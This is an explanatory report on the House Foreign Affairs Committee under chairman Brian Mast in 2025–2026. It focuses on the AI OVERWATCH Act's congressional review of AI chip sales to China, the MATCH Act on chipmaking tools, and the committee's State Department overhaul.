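# The House Foreign Affairs Committee under Brian Mast, 2025–2026

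## How Brian Mast became chairman and reorganized the committee

The House Foreign Affairs Committee is responsible for foreign policy, the State Department and export-control law in the US House of Representatives. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, has chaired it since January 2025. Its ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, is Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat and former chairman. Because the committee writes the law governing which American technology can be exported, it has become a main forum for the dispute over selling AI chips to China. Mast took the chair promising to rebuild the State Department, and chip exports became his top priority over the following year.

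### What the committee can do

The committee's basic power is to amend bills and vote on sending them to the full House, which it does at meetings called markups. A bill that never gets a markup rarely goes further. The committee also holds hearings and can issue subpoenas, which compel a witness to testify or hand over documents. The committee's *Rules of the Committee on Foreign Affairs, 119th Congress* (2025) require a majority of members to be present to report a bill to the full House or authorize a subpoena, but only two to take testimony. The chairman decides what business comes up at each meeting. The committee also reviews large arms sales to foreign governments, which the Arms Export Control Act requires the president to report to Congress, and can take up a resolution to block one.

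Export controls are rules that forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad, or require a licence for it. The House's standing rules assign them to the Foreign Affairs Committee. An older text of the *Rules of The House of Representatives of The United States* lists them under that committee, along with embassy buildings and foreign loans. The Senate's rules give export controls to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. Supporters of an export-control bill from Mast's committee therefore have to win over a different set of specialists in the Senate.

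The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), led by Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, is the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military uses. Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, told a subcommittee that the bureau's enforcement work is both civil and criminal. An export licence is the government's permission for a particular controlled sale to a particular buyer. Most trade, even with China, doesn't need one. Even an item on the Commerce Control List, the bureau's catalogue of controlled goods, may not need a licence for a given destination. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Reforms Sought by Key Lawmaker* cites a report by Mast's predecessor, which found that nearly 98 percent of the listed items that went to China in 2020 went without a licence.

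BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also sets what licence information Congress may see and disclose. Members usually change how licensing works by amending this act. In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, for example, McCaul proposed a new section on how the Commerce Department administers licences.

### The contest for the chair

Michael McCaul of Texas, Mast's predecessor, had reached the Republican Party's term limit for chairmen. He planned to seek a waiver but dropped out, according to Jewish Insider's *Pro-Israel firebrand Rep. Brian Mast to be next Foreign Affairs chair*. Mast's three remaining rivals each had a decade or two in Congress. Joe Wilson of South Carolina chaired the Middle East subcommittee, Ann Wagner of Missouri was the committee's vice chair, and Darrell Issa of California had once chaired the House Oversight committee. Mast,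 an Army bomb-disposal technician who lost both legs to an explosive device in Afghanistan in 2010, was first elected in 2016 and entered the race late.

On 9 December 2024 the House Republican Steering Committee, which recommends committee chairs, chose Mast to chair the Foreign Affairs Committee. Almost nobody had predicted it. Roll Call's *In a surprise, GOP panel recommends Mast to lead Foreign Affairs* quoted a former Republican aide as saying, "I'm floored." The full Republican conference still had to approve the choice, but it nearly always approves the panel's recommendations.

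Accounts of how Mast won differ. A single unnamed source told Jewish Insider that Donald Trump, then president-elect, had personally called Steering Committee members to press them to back Mast. The Hill's *Florida Republican brings 'America First' bent to powerful Foreign Affairs Committee* reports only that some sources "had the impression" that Trump had influence. It also quotes an unnamed Steering Committee member who said Mast "did it all on his own"; a member of the panel praised his presentation as "superb and clear". A panel member would know whether Trump had called him or her, but not necessarily whether he had called others, and has some reason to present the vote as free.

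Mast's selection can also be explained without a call from Trump. Florida Republicans wanted a committee chair from their state, and Roll Call suggested that the Steering Committee may have been granting that wish. Three Floridians on the panel, Mario Diaz-Balart, Vern Buchanan and Byron Donalds, said openly that they had advocated for Mast. Mast himself told The Hill that he has "a great relationship with President Trump", whose Mar-a-Lago home is in the area Mast represents. The account of Trump's phone calls rests on one anonymous source, though the calls may well have happened.

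Mast differed most clearly from McCaul on Ukraine. McCaul helped pass the 2024 aid package, but Mast voted against its $60 billion for Ukraine and argued that Europe had the money to pay. Republicans for Ukraine, a group that lobbies conservative lawmakers, gave Mast an "F". He also differed from McCaul in manner. The committee has traditionally worked across party lines, and Roll Call singled Mast out for his heated, personal clashes with Meeks, several of them over his language about Palestinians. Jim Costa, a California Democrat on the committee, gave the new chairman the benefit of the doubt, saying, "We'll see what he does."

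McCaul and Mast held similar views on BIS, though. McCaul accused the bureau in his report of too often putting commerce ahead of national security, and Mast held hearings on the same complaint as chairman of the oversight subcommittee under McCaul. At one hearing, he said that China was using American technology to build weapons "to sink our carriers, to kill our troops", according to *House Panel Whips BIS Mule* in the trade newsletter WTTL. At another, he told a senior BIS official, "Don't try to bullshit a bullshitter," according to WTTL's *House Panel Grills BIS Leaders*. Those officials served under Joe Biden, so the hearings were also ordinary opposition politics, but they show that Mast knew and distrusted the bureau before he chaired the full committee.

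### The new subcommittees

On 8 January 2025 the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2025) announced Mast's subcommittee chairs and its vice chairman, Issa, who was one of the defeated candidates. The committee still had seven subcommittees. The comparison below uses the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul Announces Committee Leadership Team* (2023) for the previous Congress.

| Under McCaul, 2023 | Under Mast, 2025 | What changed |
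|---|---|---|
| Africa (John James) | Africa (Chris Smith) | New chair |
| Indo-Pacific (Young Kim) | East Asia and Pacific (Young Kim) | New name |
| Europe (Tom Kean Jr.) | Europe (Keith Self) | New chair |
| Middle East, North Africa, and Central Asia (Joe Wilson) | Middle East and North Africa (Michael Lawler) | Lost Central Asia |
| No equivalent | South and Central Asia (Bill Huizenga) | New subcommittee |
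| Western Hemisphere (Maria Elvira Salazar) | Western Hemisphere (Maria Elvira Salazar) | None |
| Oversight and Accountability (Brian Mast) | Oversight and Intelligence (Cory Mills) | New name |
| Global Health, Global Human Rights, and International Organizations (Chris Smith) | No equivalent | Dropped |

Rule 14 of the new rules divided the dropped subcommittee's work among other subcommittees. The Africa subcommittee, which Smith now chaired, got the State Department's global health bureau, Western Hemisphere got the human rights bureaus, and Oversight and Intelligence got the United Nations. The rule also gave each regional subcommittee one of the State Department's regional bureaus and another part of the department to supervise. Lawler's subcommittee got management, for example, and Huizenga's got public diplomacy and the Peace Corps. This layout suits Mast's aim of rewriting the department's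 legal basis office by office.

It does not explain why Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, ended up handling export controls. Rule 14 reserves the Export Control Reform Act, including dual-use licensing, for the full committee. Huizenga's entry on the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Subcommittees* page does not mention export controls either. The Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *A New Gavel*, which announced his appointment, lists the countries in his region, from Afghanistan to Uzbekistan, but does not mention the Bureau of Industry and Security.

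Yet the subcommittee began holding hearings on BIS within months. It covered the bureau's budget in June 2025, chipmaking tools that November and enforcement in February 2026, and held sessions on India and Burma in between. On 14 July 2026, Huizenga described himself in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026) as chairman of the subcommittee that "oversees both BIS and ITA". ITA is the International Trade Administration, which promotes exports.

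Mast most likely made the arrangement at his own discretion. The chairman may refer matters to a subcommittee, and may give a regional subcommittee "such other matters" as he chooses. The second clause fits poorly because it applies to matters within the subcommittee's region, and China is outside Huizenga's. Mast has not publicly cited either clause. Whatever its formal basis, the arrangement lasts as long as the chairman wants it to, because Rule 14 also lets the full committee take back any authority that a subcommittee exercises. On the day Huizenga made that remark, the full committee questioned Kessler on export controls in the morning, and Huizenga's subcommittee took up export promotion in the afternoon. The Clerk of the House's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee* roster still listed Huizenga as chair in August 2026.

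### "Every dollar and every diplomat"

Mast had pitched himself to the Steering Committee with a one-line mission statement: "Every diplomat and every dollar puts America first." He gave The Hill examples of what he wanted to stop, such as drag shows in Ecuador and the promotion of atheism in Nepal. The Nepal example referred to a $500,000 grant for religious freedom that, he said, a humanist group may have misused. In his January 2025 announcement, he repeated the slogan with "dollar" before "diplomat" and spoke of a "clear mandate to fix the State Department".

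Mast pursued this through a State Department authorization bill. An authorization law sets up a department's offices and defines their powers, while a separate appropriations law supplies the money. Congress can fund offices it has never authorized, and it had not passed a comprehensive State Department authorization since 2002. Meeks had got a narrower one enacted as chairman in 2021, but Mast wanted a comprehensive one. He opened the markup by saying that Congress had not authorized 85% of the department, a figure he called "an exact calculation" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at State Department Reauthorization Markup*, 2025).

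That markup, on 17 and 18 September 2025, involved nearly 26 hours of debate, much of it overnight. Roll Call's *House panel backs sweeping State Department overhaul package* (2025) reported at least 225 amendments, most from Democrats. Mast had split the work into nine bills so that members could vote against the ones they disliked, and the committee approved all nine. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2025), the bills would, among other things, create an under secretary for foreign assistance, a commercial diplomacy bureau and a sanctions bureau, and abolish more than 400 reporting requirements.

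The package's bills on management, public diplomacy and political affairs passed unanimously. Two others passed 28–23: one to create new foreign aid posts after the Trump administration had shut the US Agency for International Development (USAID), and one to reauthorize the Development Finance Corporation, which invests public money in projects abroad. The last bill, a catch-all of nearly 250 pages, passed 27–24. Its original text would have let the secretary of state take passports from citizens he judged to have given material support to terrorism, including through speech. Civil liberties groups objected, and Mast offered the amendment that removed the provision.

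Meeks called the result "a rushed product" that wrote the dismantling of USAID into law. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Conclusion of Markup of State Department Authorization Bills*, he also acknowledged a bipartisan agreement on military financing for Ukraine, which few would have predicted from Mast's voting record.

Senate leaders had wanted from the start to attach a smaller set of State Department provisions to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which often carries other legislation. Congress largely did this in December 2025, when the three areas with unanimous support went into the NDAA together with the Development Finance Corporation. Mast said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds NDAA Passage with HFAC-led Amendments* (2025) that this raised the authorized share of the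 department from less than 15% to about 40%, but he did not explain how he calculated those percentages. As of June 2026, the committee vote was still the last action listed for the catch-all bill on the tracker at wtfvote.us' *Department of State Policy Provisions Act* (2025).

Mast got a substantial part of what he had promised, but through the NDAA instead of the promised stand-alone law. Most of the parts that reached the NDAA were ones Democrats had voted for.

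### China and AI chips move up the agenda

Mast's January 2025 announcement did not mention China, chips or AI. The subject first came up in Huizenga's subcommittee, which questioned Kessler about the BIS budget on 12 June 2025. The administration had requested $303 million while other agencies faced steep cuts, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Huizenga supported the request, which included a 133% rise in enforcement funding. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing* (2025), he quoted the head of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He took this as evidence that the controls worked. The full committee was still busy with the State Department, and held a hearing on the department's management and resources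 on 9 July.

On 30 September, soon after that month's markup, BIS extended its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that exporters may not supply without a licence, to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Mast himself said the same day that the committee wanted to write the rule into statute, as Inside Trade's *Foreign Affairs chair* (2025) reported. In November Huizenga's subcommittee moved on to chipmaking machines and their components. A measure restricting American investment in Chinese technology, including AI and chips, then became law in the December NDAA, and the committee counted it among its achievements.

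On 3 February 2026, Mast spoke at a conference of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. Bloomberg Government titled its report *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026). "Top priority" was the outlet's phrase, and Mast's quoted aim was narrower. He wanted to reach the point of "no Chinese military end-users" and promised to write export controls to that end into law. He was by then the lead sponsor of H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a say over chip sales.

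Mast did not present this as a disagreement with the White House. At the same event, MeriTalk reported, he said the committee would codify "pretty much all parts" of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for stricter enforcement, tracking of advanced chips and controls on more chipmaking components. But he also said American and allied companies should get the best chips first, without having to compete with Chinese firms for them. He told the audience that China was looking to buy "literally millions of chips". That objection extends to ordinary Chinese companies and to sales the administration might want to license, so stopping smugglers and military buyers would not resolve it.

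## The AI OVERWATCH Act: giving Congress a say over chip sales

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, H.R. 6875, on 18 December 2025. The bill would require the Bureau of Industry and Security to notify Congress before licensing the sale of any advanced AI chip to China, and would give Congress 30 days to stop the sale. Earlier that month, Donald Trump had decided to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 to Chinese customers. Sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer and more powerful generation, remained banned. By 7 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put a changed version of the bill into the NDAA for 2027, which the Senate had not yet passed.

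### The H200 decision and the Commerce rule

Trump made payment a condition of the H200 sales, writing on social media that 25% "will be paid to the United States of America", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. The Commerce Department then issued a rule on H200 licences in January 2026. BIS considers applications case by case, so exporters are not guaranteed a licence.

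Mast presented his bill as building on that rule. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) describes the bill as codifying "important national security requirements" from the rule, without listing them. The most likely candidates are the bill's conditions on military use and on supply for American buyers. Putting them in a statute would matter because BIS can rewrite its own rule at any time. But the bill would not codify the permission to sell, and it would cancel every existing licence to export these chips to China on the day it became law.

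### One sale, step by step

The original text of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) covers chips that fall under certain entries on the Commerce Control List and any others above set technical thresholds. One threshold is a "total processing performance" of 4,800, a score that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Another is a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, which covers chips that calculate more slowly but move data fast. Nvidia's H200 exceeds both, so the bill would cover a sale of H200s to a Chinese cloud company. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt.

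The buyer must also be connected to a "country of concern". The bill lists China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. It covers any company that is located or headquartered in one of these countries, or whose ultimate parent is, so the cloud company could not avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in Malaysia. The bill also forbids general licences, so BIS could not approve a whole class of sales at once.

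BIS would have to deny every application, including Nvidia's, until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a national security strategy on chip access. The Commerce Department would write the strategy with six other agencies and offices. The bill sets no deadline for it, so any delay by the administration would prolong the ban.

Once the ban ended, BIS could consider the order. At least 30 days before approving it, BIS would have to send the application to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, with the quantity, the end user and the licence conditions. It would also have to certify three things:

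- The licence has enforceable safeguards to ensure that the buyer does not and will not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly.
- The sale will not reduce the supply of such chips to Americans, including parts such as high-bandwidth memory.
- The sale will not harm the US advantage over China in total installed computing power.

These certifications could stop more sales than Congress would. Read literally, the third could rule out a sale of even 10,000 chips to China, because they would add to Chinese capacity and slightly narrow the American lead. An official could argue that the effect is too small to count, but that would be harder to argue for an order of a million. The first is also demanding, because the bill requires BIS to explain how the licence conditions deal with any Chinese law that obliges companies to help the security services.

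If BIS signed the certifications, Congress would have 30 days to enact a joint resolution against the sale. Within that time, both chambers would have to pass the resolution and, if the president vetoed it, override him by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a measure, so a president who wanted the sale could use up about a third of the time by waiting. In the House, the resolution would get priority only after the Foreign Affairs Committee had reported it, which would give the committee's chairman a good deal of control. If the 30 days passed without a resolution being enacted, BIS could issue the licence and Nvidia could ship.

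The bill is less strict with American companies that build data centres abroad. A "trusted United States person" could send chips to other countries without the usual licence if it kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, a company would have to meet security standards, keep at least half its computing power in the United States, pass annual audits and have no more than 10% of its ownership in countries of concern. Mast has promoted this exemption as a way to speed up exports to allies. The exemption would not help the Chinese cloud company in the example, because Nvidia would give up ownership of the chips.

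### The arms-sales model

Mast modelled the review on the one Congress has had for foreign arms sales since 1976. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), Mast said Congress should oversee chip sales to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales". The bill also uses the Senate's fast-track procedure for arms-sale resolutions.

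The chip review would be stricter than the arms-sales law in some ways. That law concerns large sales, while Mast's bill sets no minimum, so even an order for ten chips would go to Congress. The bill also has no equivalent to the arms-sales law's exception that lets the president skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency. The chip review would apply only to sales to adversaries, whereas the United States sells weapons mostly to friendly countries.

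The president's veto power weakens both reviews. In 2019 both chambers passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. A joint resolution against an H200 sale would face the same obstacle, because Congress would only need one when the administration wanted the sale to go ahead. The notice may therefore influence sales more than the vote. BIS would have to explain its reasoning in writing to two committees, and companies may avoid buyers they would not want to defend in Congress.

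### The dispute with David Sacks

David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, publicly opposed the bill the week before the committee voted. He shared an X post arguing that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China", and commented, "Correct." The post also claimed that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were behind the bill.

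Mast replied on X that he was continuing Trump's own limits on the most advanced chips. "You can advise him to sell H200 chips to China if you want," he wrote, adding that he advised the opposite. His wording presented Sacks as his opponent and Trump as an undecided president whom both men were advising.

Sacks was right that the bill would limit the president's discretion. It would cancel licences that Trump's administration had issued and block new ones until the strategy was done. His complaint is weaker against the joint resolution, because a president could veto it. Mast had a fair point about continuity on Blackwell chips, since Trump was not allowing those sales. On the H200, though, Mast was plainly trying to constrain a decision Trump had already made.

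### The markup of 21 January 2026

At the markup, the committee adopted Mast's substitute for his original bill without objection. He said he had based it partly on "technical assistance" from the administration, so some officials had helped draft a bill that Sacks was attacking. The substitute added a second, higher threshold, above which chip sales would be banned. Chips between the two thresholds, such as the H200, would go through the review. Meeks said the ban would stop sales of Blackwell chips for at least two years.

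Meeks had introduced his own bill in December to ban H200 sales too, but it had not had a markup. He still praised Mast's compromise for its "robust guardrails that would delay those sales". Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, tried to add a non-binding statement that selling H200s to China, which Trump had decided to allow, endangers national security. Republicans were willing to restrict the sales but voted it down along party lines. Mast said the statement would disregard the conditions the bill placed on sales.

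The committee approved the bill 42–2, with Darrell Issa voting present. Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia, both Republicans, voted no and did not explain why at the meeting. Issa objected that the bill would turn Congress into a regulator, and said "Congress is not a good regulator." He wanted the review to come at the start of an application so it would not hold up production.

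Issa's objection is the most practical one on record. In the example above, Nvidia might have finished making the 10,000 chips before it learned whether it could ship them. An earlier review would fix that, but Congress would then judge the sale before BIS had settled the licence conditions, on which most of the certifications depend.

At the meeting, Bill Huizenga discussed the social media campaign against the bill and claimed that people were "literally being paid" to hold these opinions. Roll Call's account of the meeting includes no evidence from him for this claim.

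### The case for and against selling

Mast bases his argument on the military use of AI. At the markup he said that if the subject were "war games on Xbox", Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang could sell to anyone he wanted. He described Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, as "Chinese military companies" that spy on the United States. That phrase is also a formal Pentagon designation, but the bill would require BIS to judge each buyer by what it does rather than rely on the Pentagon's list.

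Some of Mast's allies want to go further than keeping chips from the Chinese military. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, said when he co-sponsored the bill that "we must starve China of the compute they need to compete." Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. On this view, any large Chinese buyer helps China catch up, so it hardly matters whether the cloud company in the example has military customers.

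The advocacy group FDD Action supports the bill. Its *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) treats America's lead in chips as critical to national security. Endorsing the Senate version that April, FDD Action (2026) quoted an estimate, phrased from China's perspective, that the American advantage in compute may be "one to two orders of magnitude", or 10 to 100 times. It also argued that American firms should not have to wait behind Chinese ones for scarce chips.

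Both sides can cite a gap of that size. It suggests that the controls have hurt China, as did the DeepSeek remark that Huizenga quoted in 2025. But if the lead is that large, a few thousand H200s would not close it. The risk depends on volume, which is presumably why Mast keeps talking about "millions" of chips.

In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said the nation "is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". By this argument, Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia chips will keep using them and Nvidia's software, and will have less reason to fund a Chinese rival's development, while a ban would give that rival a captive market.

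Selling American chips to China would create dependence only if Chinese buyers then slowed their investment in domestic ones. If Beijing wants its own chip industry whatever Nvidia sells, the sales give China computing power without making it dependent. The bill would have the intelligence community examine this question, and the strategy it requires must include a finding on whether China would "cease or reduce" its own chip efforts if it had access to American designs. The strategy must also estimate how capable Chinese AI would be on domestic chips alone, which tests Mast's side of the argument. If it would be nearly as capable, withholding the H200 would cost Nvidia sales and gain little security.

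Events in 2026 did little to support Huang's argument, since H200s cannot keep Chinese developers loyal to Nvidia if it no longer sells them, whatever the reason. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it earned $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips.

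Smuggling complicates both positions. According to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026), Huang conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The smuggling suggests that Chinese buyers still badly want Nvidia's chips, which fits the claim that withholding them hurts. It also means that a law about licences would not reach all of the trade, since smugglers do not apply for licences.

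Huang and Mast are closer on supply. Huang also testified that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country, which is roughly what the bill's second and third certifications are meant to secure. Their remaining disagreement is over who should check that this happens.

### From the committee to the defence bill

A stand-alone bill would have needed floor time in both chambers. The NDAA offered a better chance, but in 2025 Congress had dropped another chip-control provision from it, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American buyers before selling abroad. Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House backing.

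Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had championed the GAIN AI Act, introduced a Senate version of AI OVERWATCH on 30 April 2026. Its three Republican and three Democratic sponsors included Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) kept most of Mast's structure but left out the joint resolution. BIS would still have to notify the two committees and wait, but Congress would have to pass an ordinary law to stop a sale.

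Mast's amendment to the House defence bill, dated 27 June 2026, matches Banks's text almost clause for clause and restores the joint resolution.

| | Mast's bill, December 2025 | Banks's bill, April 2026 | Mast's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips | Licence possible after review | Banned | Banned |
| H200 | Licence possible after review | Licence possible after review | Licence possible after review |
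| Joint resolution to block a sale | Yes, with fast-track procedures | No | Yes, without the fast track |
| Wait before BIS may approve | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days, or 60 in summer |
| Commerce may first change the thresholds | 18 months after the strategy | 24 months after the strategy | 24 months after the strategy |

The June amendment is weaker than it looks. Without the fast track, a resolution would have to compete with other congressional business for time, and 30 days is very short for that. The longer summer wait would not help either, because the deadline for enacting a resolution stays at 30 days. That wait applies to applications that BIS submits between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress is mostly away.

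The ban on the strongest chips is firmer. Both 2026 texts set the upper threshold at a processing score of 21,000. They also ban chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 that exceed much lower scores, so Nvidia could not avoid the ban by designing a new chip that scored 20,900. The H200 falls outside the ban because it was on the market before that date.

Banks got his bill into the Senate's defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The defence bill also includes the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act, on tracking exported chips. Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

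The package still needed the support of Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, because that committee handles export controls in the Senate. Faisal described him as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. On 3 December 2026, shortly before opening the hearing at which Huang testified, Scott signalled his support for the first time, in a Politico report quoted by Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He said at the hearing, "We are here today because our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

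Faisal reported that the negotiated version would ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months, down from the two years that Meeks had cited. The 18 months are probably the wait before Commerce may start changing the thresholds, as the two years are in the earlier texts, where the ban itself has no end date. If so, an administration could loosen the ban sooner, but it would still have to choose to do so. The negotiated version would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, which Mast's 2025 bill left mostly to the strategy and to security standards for trusted firms. Faisal also mentioned a 30-day window for Congress to "block" other sales. The final wording will determine whether that means Mast's joint resolution or only Banks's waiting period.

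### Trump's position and the state of the bill

Trump sent mixed signals through the autumn. Asked in November about new chip restrictions, he said, "If you did do something, you could have a blow-up with China," and added that he understood both sides, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. Yet Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cited sources who said that Trump had three times approved curbs on Nvidia's sales to China and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled them. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said, on his return from Asia with Trump, that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". None of this commits Trump to signing or vetoing the package. To veto it, he would have to reject the whole defence bill,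 which is much of the reason for attaching the package to that bill.

Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the measures when he spoke at a defence forum in California that December. He claimed that over 60% of Americans opposed sending China the highest-end chips. In the survey he cited, 57% supported strict limits on such sales and 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). A higher figure, 64%, came from a broader question about whether chip trade policy should prioritise preventing a Chinese military advantage.

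As of 7 December 2026, the AI OVERWATCH Act was not law. The Senate had not passed the final defence bill, and Trump had not signed it. On 4 December, negotiators had not yet released the final text, which Bloomberg expected within days.

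## Working with Gregory Meeks: chipmaking tools, chip tracking and party disputes

Limits on chip sales do little if China can make comparable chips itself or smuggle in American ones. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up both problems in early 2026, with wide support from both parties. Mast and Meeks worked together most closely on chipmaking machines. They disagreed over foreign aid and how hard to press the Trump administration. Because the Democrats won the House in November 2026, Meeks is likely to take the chair.

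### The letter on chipmaking tools

On 9 February 2026 Mast and Meeks wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about chipmaking equipment. Four Republicans and four Democrats signed the letter, which appears in full in the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter* (2026). The signers included Bill Huizenga and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the chair and ranking member of the South and Central Asia subcommittee, and John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China.

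Chip factories need some machines that American companies do not make. The most important are lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and the leading supplier is Dutch. The first Trump administration persuaded the Netherlands not to sell China the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. But controls on some other foreign tools apply only to specified Chinese companies. Any other Chinese company can buy these tools, and American officials then have little chance of finding out where the tools end up. Officials need Beijing's permission to inspect a site, may wait months for it, and travel with Chinese security escorts.

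The signatories therefore wanted allies to stop selling the most critical tools and parts to anyone in China. They asked the administration to set allies a deadline and, if necessary, to block the use of American components in machines bound for China. They also wanted limits on servicing, because machines already in China need constant maintenance. Their main evidence was that Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China had doubled in 2023 and doubled again in 2024. Some of that growth may have been stockpiling by buyers who expected tighter rules. If so, a long public deadline would risk more stockpiling.

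### The MATCH Act

Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican who had signed the letter, introduced the MATCH Act, H.R. 8170, on 2 April 2026. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), a bill-tracking page, lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic cosponsors.

The committee worked from a rewritten text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (Baumgartner, 2026), which defined a "key chokepoint" tool as a chipmaking machine or component that no country of concern makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. BIS and the State Department would draw up the list of these tools, but the bill sets a minimum that includes several existing Commerce Control List categories. The agencies would also have to consider parts such as lasers, optics and electrostatic chucks, which hold a silicon wafer in place while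 a machine works on it.

Allies would have to require licences for sales of these tools anywhere in China, and normally refuse them. They would also have to restrict a much wider range of goods going to Chinese toolmakers and to Chinese plants that make advanced chips. Servicing would need a licence too, including remote software updates and training. Existing foreign-owned factories in China are exempt, so a Korean chipmaker could keep equipping its plant there.

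| Days after the act becomes law | What the administration must do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Start asking allies to adopt the controls |
| 90 | Finish its review of chokepoint tools and Chinese plants |
| 120 | Report to Congress on the diplomacy |
| 240 | Certify that all allied suppliers have complied, or name those that have not |
| Up to 300 | Do the same, if Commerce has used its one extension |

If the Netherlands refused, Commerce would have to control Dutch machines itself. It could claim jurisdiction over any machine with any American content, or forbid American suppliers to provide essential parts for machines going to China. BIS would also write to the chief executives of the foreign toolmakers to warn them of the penalties. If the Dutch government later adopted matching controls, Washington could lift its own, but would have to restore them if the Dutch rules weakened. The act would expire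 after five years.

This threat is credible only while foreign toolmakers depend on American parts. Using it would give them a reason to find other suppliers, which is a good argument for trying diplomacy first. Under one clause, which could weaken the threat, the bill does not direct the agencies to adopt unilateral controls that allied controls fail to match in practice. The clause protects American toolmakers from losing sales to foreign rivals, but an administration reluctant to confront an ally could cite it as a reason to wait.

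The committee's text was milder than the original bill. The original gave allies 150 days, according to the Office of Rep. Goodlander's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reported that the original also named five Chinese chip companies in the statute, and that the sponsors later dropped a blanket ban on one class of etching tool. The bill targeted whole companies to stop a firm from buying a machine for an old factory and moving it to an advanced one, Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* explained. The committee's text still targets whole companies, but covers a narrower group of chipmakers.

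In June, Baumgartner offered the act as an amendment to the defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Under this version, Commerce no longer needs three other departments to agree before it extends the deadline, and the administration can send its certifications to Congress confidentially.

Mast said of the equipment, "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips," according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). That is too strong, because the bill is aimed partly at Chinese plants that already make advanced chips, and Mast signed a letter in February warning that China was upgrading imported tools and trying to build its own. The realistic aim is to keep Chinese production smaller and less advanced than it would otherwise be.

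### The Chip Security Act

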